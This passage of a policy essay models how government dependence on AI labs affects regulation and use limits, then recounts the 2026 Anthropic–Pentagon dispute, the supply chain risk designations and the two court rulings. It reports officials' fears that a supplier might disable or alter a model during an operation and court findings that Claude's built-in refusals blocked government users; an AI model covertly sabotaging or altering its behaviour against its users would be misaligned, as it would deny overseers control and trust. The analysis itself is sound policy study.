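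A lab can be too big to fail without being hard to replace. If it went bankrupt, its model would still exist and a new owner could run it for the army the next day, so its S can be small even if the company matters enormously to the stock market. A small lab with the only model cleared for some secret task would have a large S but matter little to the market. Leicht's argument is also about the withdrawal of support, and more argument is needed to show that officials would waive a penalty for the same reasons.

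*The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an article on the national security law website Just Security, argues that a government that will not regulate the most powerful AI labs still needs them and "remains at their mercy". Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic said could find and exploit software flaws that developers had not yet discovered. Anthropic chose to hold the model back, giving access to a small number of critical-infrastructure companies and committing $100 million to help them strengthen their defences. The article points out that no American regulator could have required Anthropic to do this or prevented a wide release.

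This is a strong argument that dependence without regulation is dangerous, but it offers little evidence about whether dependence prevents regulation. The article attributes the lack of federal rules to the administration's focus on the race with China, partisanship, and disputes over whether federal law should override state law. Of these, only the race with China has much to do with the government's need for the labs.

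### Dependence as a reason to inspect

The main reply is that governments often regulate a company closely because they can't do without it. Sitaraman and Pascal describe an American tradition of treating essential, concentrated industries as public utilities. Railways could not own the coal companies whose goods they carried, because they would have favoured their own coal. AT&T, the old telephone monopoly, had public service duties and regulated rates, and still made enough to pay for research at Bell Labs. If electricity or telephone service fails, everyone suffers, so the state wants to know in advance whether the company is sound. Just Security draws a similar comparison with bank stress tests, proposing that regulators test the most capable models before release and pause those that fail.

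There is some sign of this with AI. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months, far more scrutiny than an ordinary software firm gets. But a customer inspects for its own purposes. The Pentagon wants to know whether a supplier keeps secrets and whether its model works on classified networks. It has much less reason to ask whether the public version would help an amateur make a weapon, or whether the lab paused training when it said it would.

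Closer inspection can make up for the lost threat of exclusion. In the example, a regulator that caught one violation in four and excluded every offender imposed an expected cost of 15. A regulator that never excludes anyone, but catches nine violations in ten and fines each 12, imposes an expected cost of 10.8. Both exceed the 8 that the lab would spend on tests, so either is enough to make it run them. The reply therefore works only if inspectors look at the lab's development commitments and somebody acts on what they find.

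The government's attempt to shut out Anthropic in 2026 counts against the simplest version of the view that dependence shields a lab, because officials moved against a supplier they had said they needed. But they were responding to the company's refusal to drop its use limits. A government that badly wants a product may forgive a skipped safety test much more readily than a refusal to supply.

A low number of penalties wouldn't settle whether dependence shields a lab either. Braithwaite described a classification of 96 Australian regulators that identified a group with enormous powers they never or hardly ever used. In that group, the central bank could take over other banks, and the oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig at huge expense. He suggested that such power might let a regulator "speak softly" and still get compliance. The powers could just as plausibly have been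 too costly to use. He acknowledged that the data could not measure how effective the agencies were. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need a record of violations that doesn't come from the regulator, such as outside audits or leaked documents.

With such a record, it would be best to compare similar offences by labs that differ in how hard they are to replace. If dependence shields labs, the hard-to-replace ones should get lighter penalties, and there should be evidence that defence officials asked for leniency. If dependence invites scrutiny, those labs should face more inspections and fines at least as large. If labs that sell nothing to the government were treated just as leniently, that would point to Lindblom's explanation. If the regulator never learned of the offence, that would point to the information gap.

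Following one lab as its S changes would be better still. The Pentagon's agreements with seven companies in May 2026, for example, made each easier to replace on classified networks. If the lack of a substitute had been protecting any of them, regulators should have grown bolder with that company afterwards. If regulators stayed just as lenient, the likelier cause would be fear of losing investment, or ignorance.

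## The case against leaving limits to suppliers

A private company arguably should not have this kind of leverage over an elected government, even if the leverage protects the lab's limits on how its AI is used. Defence officials raise this objection to defend the authority of the president, who commands the armed forces. Several lawyers and policy analysts raise it to defend the authority of Congress, and they would not let the Pentagon set the limits either.

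### The claim of elected officials

When Hegseth moved against Anthropic on 27 February, he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In his post, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Department of War*, he wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He wanted an *"any lawful use" term*, a contract clause that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it.

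Emil Michael had made the same case more calmly earlier that month. He told reporters that Congress passes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and everyone complies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He argued that a company that adds its own rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed" is making policy without having been elected. He said he did want guardrails, as long as they suited military work.

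People who dislike the current officials can accept much of this argument. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers the Pentagon's threats disproportionate but agrees that the military must control how it uses its tools, just as nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the F-35 fighter and then choose its missions. He also asks readers to imagine a different president in 2029 and a lab, say xAI, that refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. That president should be able to drop xAI. A supplier's veto would cover cases like this too, so anyone who defends it has to defend it for suppliers whose values they reject.

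Someone also has to interpret each limit. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, asked what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive", and whether parking an aircraft carrier near a hostile coast is defensive if the other country thinks otherwise. If the contract leaves such questions to the supplier, two short exceptions could give it a say in many decisions.

Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found 25 pages of terms in Anthropic's contract, including a ban on planning missile or bomb strikes. He said three months of negotiation followed, much of it about hypothetical attacks. Anthropic agreed to an exception for one in which hundreds of drones attack a sleeping base. In another, a hypersonic missile leaves 90 seconds to respond. Michael said the company told him to call whenever he needed an exception, an account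 Anthropic has called "patently false". Whoever is right about the call, Michael had reason to complain that he couldn't foresee every exception a department of three million people would need.

### The supplier as a danger

Officials also argue that a supplier able to stop an operation is dangerous whatever its intentions. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic afterwards asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a possible threat to the military's access to Claude. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's fear that the software might go down or refuse an instruction in the next such fight and leave troops at risk. He said that when he raised this with Hegseth, the leadership realised how much it depended on one company.

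The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, later made this argument to an appeals court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology can create an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

The danger is real, but it is more likely to come from refusals trained into the model than from a deliberate shutdown. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model it has already delivered, so it could not switch off Claude Gov in the middle of a raid. The appeals court did find that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). An "any lawful use" clause would not by itself remove those refusals, because changing a contract does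 not retrain a model, and it would not prevent an ordinary software failure. A second supplier would help with both problems, provided staff could switch in time. Michael's fear is therefore a better argument against relying on one lab than against letting labs set limits.

### The argument from power

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, sympathises with the democratic argument but makes what he calls a more "basic and brutal" one. His article *Anthropic and Alignment* begins with international law, which he thinks matters only when some state has the force to impose it. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson argues, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the American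 military, and no government would tolerate one outside its control. He concludes that either the company accepts a subordinate position, or the government destroys it or removes Amodei.

Readers disagreed about what Thompson was defending. The blogger John Gruber (2026) quotes the journalist Nilay Patel, who called Thompson's argument "a full-throated case for fascism". Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations, and added that Congress was missing from the dispute.

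Thompson does not want Anthropic destroyed, and he accepts that current models don't rival the military. His argument is mainly a good prediction of how states behave, but a state's incentive to crush a rival does not make crushing it right. His two options also leave out the ordinary one of buying from another supplier, though he mentions it himself when he says the stand-off was arguably ending as it should, with the department replacing Claude. And if powerful AI makes a lab a rival to the state, a lab that agrees to every military request is a potential rival too, since it could change its mind later. His argument therefore implies that the state should control every frontier lab, including those that comply.

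### What a dependent government can do

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the American sociologist Richard Emerson gave a general account of how a weaker party can escape another's power. He argued that the power of A over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants something A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, counting what B must give up to use the alternatives. Replacement loss, S, is a way to quantify the same idea.

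Emerson's example is two children who have only each other to play with. A third child moves in and befriends one of them, who then needs the original friend less and slowly comes to dominate that friend. Emerson thought such imbalances were unstable because the stronger party tends to use its power, and the weaker party then tries to reduce that power. He identified four ways to restore the balance, and a government can try each of them on a lab.

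An agency can lower its demands by no longer using AI for some tasks or by settling for an older model. Some Pentagon staff went back to searching data by hand, but a military at war is unlikely to cut back willingly.

A government can find alternatives, as Michael did when he brought OpenAI and xAI onto classified networks. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, recommends *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the models' numerical parameters. A government with its own copy can keep running it whatever the developer later decides. But Grogan also notes that most of the leading open reasoning models come from China, which makes them an awkward choice for the American military.

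The government can grant status to the lab so that the lab values the relationship more. Emerson's examples range from prestige to money, and he points out that the giver gives up little by granting prestige. Michael called Anthropic a "national champion" in the middle of the dispute. Security clearances, contracts and help with data-centre permits all give a lab more to lose by refusing.

Finally, the weaker party can form a coalition with others in its position, so that the stronger party has no one else to deal with. Federal agencies could agree to buy only on the same terms, or allied governments could negotiate together.

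Emerson distinguished all of these from *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party changes its own values so that giving in hurts less. The Pentagon has said it has "no interest" in mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so it could write both limits into its own rules and stop minding Anthropic's. Emerson warned that someone who adapts this way remains exposed to the next demand. The department would be just as dependent on Anthropic, which could add a third limit a year later. This helps explain why officials resisted a clause forbidding things they said they did not want to do.

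### When the government can punish

A government can also increase what a lab loses by refusing to drop a use limit. Suppose the lab values the limit at 40 and would lose only a government contract worth 5 by refusing, so it refuses. If the government could also destroy the lab's other business, worth 60, the lab would lose 65 by refusing, so it would yield, even though its model is just as hard to replace as before.

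A use limit therefore holds only if it costs the government less than S and is worth more to the lab than everything the government would take away. Courts matter because they can block the punishment. If the lab thinks the punishment has a one-in-two chance of surviving a lawsuit, it expects to lose 5 + 30 = 35 by refusing, and it holds out. If it thinks the chance is three in four, it expects to lose 50 and gives in.

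The government threatened more than Anthropic's contract. Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that this covered dealings "even if unrelated to the military". Thompson pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google host Anthropic's models and all have military contracts, so the ban as announced would have decimated the company. He thought, however, that the ban exceeded what the law allowed. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'* reports that Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

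Such a ban resembles Emerson's coalition in that it is meant to leave the lab with no other customers. But his coalitions form among parties who each want to resist the stronger one, and most of these contractors had no quarrel with Anthropic.

Dependence should discourage a government from ruining a supplier, because the government would lose what it supplies, but it may sometimes provoke the government instead. Before the ban, a senior defence official, speaking anonymously, complained to Axios about how painful it would be to disentangle Claude, and promised to make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this". The official's account suggests that the difficulty of leaving had become part of the grievance.

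Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing industry in emergencies, to make Anthropic tailor its model to the military's needs, Axios reported. This gave him a way to punish the company without losing Claude. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to security. The two descriptions of Claude do conflict, but the threats work together because a government can compel a supplier while it still needs the product and shut the supplier out when it no longer does.

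None of this follows from the claim that elected officials should control the military. Rozenshtein thinks the two principles are compatible: a company may refuse work it finds objectionable, the government may buy elsewhere, and "neither side gets to conscript the other". Castro (2026) makes the same distinction in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, describing an ordinary procurement disagreement that became coercion when officials turned to emergency powers. He also notes that aerospace and cybersecurity contractors routinely attach safety standards and operating limits to what they sell. But the government can realistically walk away only while S is small.

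### Why a contract cannot replace a law

Rozenshtein's main argument for legislation is that one company's refusal can't restrain the government for long. If Anthropic holds firm, the government will get unrestricted AI from another company. Only a law binds the government after it changes suppliers or presidents. Congress already attaches conditions to weapons, intelligence collection and military purchasing. He suggests that it could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what terms, say what companies must or must not build into them, and require public reporting on their use.

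In the earlier bargaining example, the government left the lab because a mediocre supplier would allow a use worth 50 that the lab refused, which brought the supplier's offer to 55 after switching costs. If a statute forbids that use, the mediocre supplier can't legally provide it either, and its offer falls to 5. The limit then survives however small S becomes, as long as officials obey the law.

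Castro adds that companies and officials will treat any guardrail as negotiable if contract pressure can remove it. He would still let developers build in technical safeguards as a backstop. He also thinks the two red lines differ because refusing to help with domestic surveillance follows long-standing legal protections, whereas reasonable people disagree about autonomous targeting. A lab therefore has a weaker claim to decide for everyone about weapons, although it can still judge whether its own model is reliable enough.

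Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, asks what a lab can do if the government breaks its word. OpenAI announced an agreement with three red lines and some structural safeguards, and said it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms. Duffy observes that Anthropic had also assumed it was free to walk away, and the government punished it for doing so. She calls this the "enforcement paradox". Among other steps, she wants Congress to make clear that powers meant for foreign adversaries can't be used to retaliate against American companies. That would bring the lab's potential loss in the example back down from 65 towards 5, though it would not create any use limits.

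Almost everyone in the dispute agrees in principle that Congress should have the final say. Michael appealed to the laws it had passed, Thompson called for new ones on surveillance, and Amodei told an interviewer that Congress should set the guardrails, according to The Singju Post. They disagree about who should decide until Congress acts.

### What "lawful" leaves open

Michael answers that existing law should govern in the meantime. Amodei objects that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a picture of almost anyone's life, for millions of people at once. Thompson, who rejects Anthropic's veto, concedes that many supposed safeguards against surveillance were just the effort it used to take.

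Michael told Pirate Wires that AI companies also buy databases and scrape the internet at enormous scale, so it was "sort of nuts" for one of them to object when the Pentagon did. That's a fair criticism of the companies' conduct, but a lab can't use what it learns to arrest anyone, and the case for restricting governments has always rested on powers that companies don't have.

A law's effect also depends on who interprets it. Thompson notes that the National Security Agency belongs to the same department, and that Edward Snowden's leaks showed how creatively the agency could read surveillance law. The rules on autonomous weapons are largely the department's own policies, which it can rewrite. If the word "autonomous" appeared in a statute instead of a contract, government lawyers would have to answer Luckey's question about what it means, and they might do so in secret. A statute would restrain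 them much more if it also gave judges or inspectors access to the records.

Congress can be slow to act. Duffy could find little from it by 27 February except a letter from four senators asking both sides to keep talking, which arrived as the negotiations were about to end. Congress could also authorise the surveillance or forbid labs to refuse, and anyone who wants legislators to decide has to accept that possibility.

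The podcast host Robert Wiblin says a person can believe that elected officials should set the rules and still see that following this principle today would cause serious harm. He thinks it is legitimate to weigh the principle against the harm. On that view, a supplier's limit can be justified as a stopgap, especially if the supplier states it openly, keeps it narrow and gives it up when a legislature decides the question.

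### Taking over the lab

A government that can neither replace a lab nor accept its terms could nationalise it. Ackerman (2026) calls for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* because he thinks oligarchs should not own a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats such demands as a familiar reaction to every major new technology.

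The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a gradual path in which the government first requires reports and tests, then attaches conditions to training and release, then brings the lab into classified work with priority access to its computing power. Seizure becomes a serious option only if those steps fail or a crisis occurs. The article lists military dependence among the likely triggers, because a state that relies on a model for targeting or cyber operations will demand "assured access and override rights". It predicts that the leading American labs will stay in private hands but operate increasingly like regulated strategic infrastructure.

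A government that takes over an AI lab could destroy what it wanted from the lab. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years doing technical work at a frontier lab, describes a hypothetical case. The government forces a lab to remove its model's refusals. A few senior safety researchers resign, their teams reorganise, and new models arrive more slowly. Investors become nervous, so the government guarantees the lab's debts and demands board seats in return. It ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. The scenario assumes that staff would rather leave than cooperate. But jhallard also points to a real example, Meta, which hired top researchers for tens of millions of dollars each and by early 2026 had still not caught up with the leading labs.

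In the original example, switching would have left the government with 65. If a takeover reduced the value of the lab's model from 100 to 60, the government would have done better to switch. More generally, nationalisation makes sense as a way to end dependence only if it destroys less value than S, so a government with decent alternatives has little reason to try it.

Part-ownership is a milder possibility. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Shares might give officials more influence over a lab's use limits, but they would also make it costlier to enforce the lab's development commitments. In the earlier case, the government excludes a lab for skipping its safety tests because exclusion is worth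 20 to the public and S is only 15. If the government owns a tenth of the lab, and exclusion would cut the lab's value by 100, the government loses another 10 on its shares. Exclusion then costs 25, more than the 20 it is worth, so the government doesn't exclude the lab.

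## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

If the bargaining model is right, a hard-to-replace lab can keep a use limit when the government loses less than S by accepting it and the lab would rather lose whatever the government can take away than give the limit up. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most direct test of this so far. Officials had admitted that they needed Claude, the company refused to drop two limits, and the government responded with a ban and two security designations. Because Anthropic sued, many of the emails and memos are now public.

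### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", according to the findings of Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Emil Michael then traded emails and draft clauses for three months from 4 December.

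On 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memo on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services. The memo probably made it harder for the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits, since an exception for one supplier would now break a rule meant for all of them.

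Amodei's emails defended the limits mostly on technical grounds. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On 15 January he told Michael that the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would erode the purpose for which it was founded. Pentagon officials therefore had some reason to wonder whether the limits they were accepting would lapse once the models were reliable enough, or might never lapse because they rested on the company's values.

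Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and did not say the models were unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other federal agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

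Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, although it would have kept Claude in service. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation and a government-wide ban. The public record doesn't explain why. One practical difficulty is that Anthropic's engineers would have had to train a new model to remove the refusals, even if an order could have overridden a contract clause. The military might not want to rely on software that engineers had made under compulsion.

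Anthropic refused on 26 February, knowing what Hegseth had threatened. It was therefore risking far more than a $200 million contract.

### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, adding, "We don't need it, we don't want it". But in the same post he gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic but required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

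The six-month phase-out is the clearest sign of the Pentagon's dependence. Officials called Anthropic a danger to national security but were unwilling to switch Claude off that weekend. In the model's terms, S was large enough to delay the government's exit but not to prevent it. The two sides signed no new terms, so Anthropic's old policy presumably still covered military use of Claude during the phase-out.

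Agencies with no part in the dispute acted faster. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the civil service, blocked Claude the same day. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission cut off access within days, and the agency that looks after nuclear warheads issued stop-work orders. On 2 March, three days after the president banned Claude, health department officials told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

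Michael then set out the formal justification in a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the determination that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed that the two sides were very close to a deal. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove the company's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it to 6 March.

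Michael argued in his memo that the risk had grown in stages as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role" in operations, became hostile in the press, and finally questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found little support for the claims about the approval role and the military operation. The "approval role" was Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its own limits if the Pentagon called. Amodei had also told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to how the military had used its tools in the operation.

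### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. In 2010, Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces, because it feared that hostile states would attack military systems through their suppliers. The newer is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but other differences between the statutes decided the two cases.

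| | Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm? | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What might they do? | sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What can officials exclude the supplier from? | sensitive national security systems | an agency's contracts, and subcontracts for that agency's work |
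| Where did Anthropic sue? | federal trial court in San Francisco | the D.C. Circuit, the only court the Act allows |
| Who won? | Anthropic, 27 August | the Pentagon, 25 September |

The 2018 Act gives a supplier 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, and bars every other court from reviewing an exclusion under the Act. Anthropic therefore had to split its case. It challenged in San Francisco the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, and it challenged the designation under the 2018 Act in the D.C. Circuit.

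The early rulings also split. On 26 March Lin suspended all the measures challenged in her court, though she did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. According to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, the administration complied and let federal employees and contractors keep using it. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. The judges wrote that a suspension would make the military prolong its dealings with an unwanted AI supplier during a war. So from April Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies and to contractors for non-military work, but the Pentagon could still exclude it from military work.

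### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier and could have dropped Claude using its ordinary purchasing powers, but she objected to what officials had done beyond that. She did not hold that the Pentagon had to accept the two limits.

Lin mainly found that the officials had punished Anthropic for speaking. Under the First Amendment, the company had to show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. Lin found evidence of that motive in the officials' statements. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology, and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons for distrusting it. No official had mentioned a supply chain risk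 until newspapers reported the dispute, and the ban came one day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It also argued that officials would not have kept negotiating if Anthropic's speech had been the problem. To Lin, the negotiations suggested instead that officials were punishing Anthropic for the publicity, because they seemed ready to sign a deal quietly after punishing the company publicly.

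She also cited a filing in which the government worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed, so she reasoned that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have saved the company. This seems one of her weaker points, because Hegseth had offered Anthropic that way out three days earlier.

Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government barred it from federal work and labeled it a risk. She thought a response would have mattered because Michael had misunderstood the technology. The main danger he described in his memo was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access a model after delivery, and the government didn't dispute that evidence. Government lawyers argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin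 answered that the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version and that the department decides when to install it, so there had been time to hear from Anthropic first.

The judge read the statute's terms "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" as describing covert attacks, rather than open disagreement about a contract. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. The law required Hegseth to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but he had merely asserted this and discussed no alternatives. Government lawyers conceded that no statute let him bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

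Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers, and some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, agreed with Lin that invoking national security can't end a court's review. But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical tool.

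### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from performing certain tasks. Some of these restrictions had already blocked government users. The dispute over the overseas operation had then left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

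The case turned largely on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, the majority instead took the word to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good or bad reasons. It read "deny", another word in the definition, as declining to allow. On this reading, a supplier that designs its product to decline some tasks poses a supply chain risk even if it does so openly and with good intentions. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". (CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and dislikes the ruling.)

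The majority also responded to the evidence that Anthropic can't reach a delivered model, arguing that the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. This is a better argument than Michael's original fear of a remote shutdown. Lin thought testing before installation dealt with the problem. Testing should catch a refusal in any situation the testers think to try, but a model may still refuse in one they did not foresee. That is true of every lab's models, so it is a weak reason to exclude Anthropic in particular.

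The judges deferred to Hegseth on how broad the exclusion should be. They held that he could make "a clean break" without examining every way each contractor might use Claude. Anthropic complained that he had claimed urgency to skip the advance notice the Act normally requires. That urgency is hard to reconcile with a removal period of 180 days. The majority found that any error was harmless because the department had sent its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider.

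The majority also rejected the free speech claim. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on statutory grounds. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something subversive and deceptive because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding functions, and she found support in the law's legislative history. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

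Henderson's warning seems right, and the majority's reading covers much more than Anthropic's two contract clauses. According to the opinion, Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Those refusals are also design choices that deny a function, as is any technical control of the kind OpenAI calls its safety stack. An official would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary, and no sensible official would exclude a lab for refusing to explain nerve agents. But if nearly every frontier lab fits the definition, a particular lab's protection depends mostly on the official's judgement.

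The ruling may therefore affect development commitments as well as use limits, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is part of developing it. A lab could promise a regulator that it will train in a refusal, and the Pentagon could then treat that refusal as a supply chain risk. Technical controls are also the best way to enforce a limit against a customer who might break a contract, but under this reading they give the customer grounds to exclude the supplier.

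### How far the two rulings conflict

The two courts can both be right about the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower statute. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that officials were punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon was rejecting a supplier that would not accept its terms. They may have differed partly because they were judging different acts. Lin had to assess two angry social media posts and a ban that covered even the housing finance regulator. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain.

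Neither court gave a lab the right to sell to the government with limits attached. Lin protected Anthropic's right to argue for its limits in public and struck down the penalties beyond the loss of the Pentagon's business. In the earlier example, a lab that refused would lose a contract worth 5 and perhaps other business worth 60. Under the two rulings, the loss falls between the contract alone and both together, because the lab can lose its own Pentagon contracts and its place in other companies' Pentagon work but keeps its other customers.

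That could still change, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) made the related criticism that the judges had relied on a dictionary although Congress's own words described different threats.

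A week later 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that they called the security rationale a pretext, because the department had announced the penalty on social media before doing any of the formal work. They also complained that the department had never explained why it should have a capacity for mass domestic surveillance or how it could use one lawfully. They argued that the ruling would govern every defence contractor in the country, because no other court can review exclusions under the 2018 Act.

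Their brief joined others that mostly supported Anthropic. Before the September ruling, outside groups had filed 15 briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. One of the 15 came from employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google. The number of briefs is poor evidence of who is right about the law, but it suggests that other companies saw the designation as a threat to themselves.

By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive. The government had also appealed Lin's March order to a different appeals court, which put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

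### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic never agreed to drop either limit. But the limits applied to the Pentagon only while it was using Claude, and the Pentagon decided to stop. Anthropic's refusal did not restrict what the military could do with another lab's model.

The cost to Anthropic is harder to establish. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation before a planned share offering. Lin's order cites Anthropic's forecast that, if all the restrictions stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions" from its total revenue in 2026. Lin suspended most of the restrictions within a month, so the actual loss was probably much smaller. Anthropic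 also had a reason to estimate high, because it needed to show serious harm to win its case.

Some of the harm was immediate. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for non-defence work it was doing for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, alarmed about the consequences of being associated with it. Trade associations told the court that their members were terminating contracts and reworking products that contained Claude.

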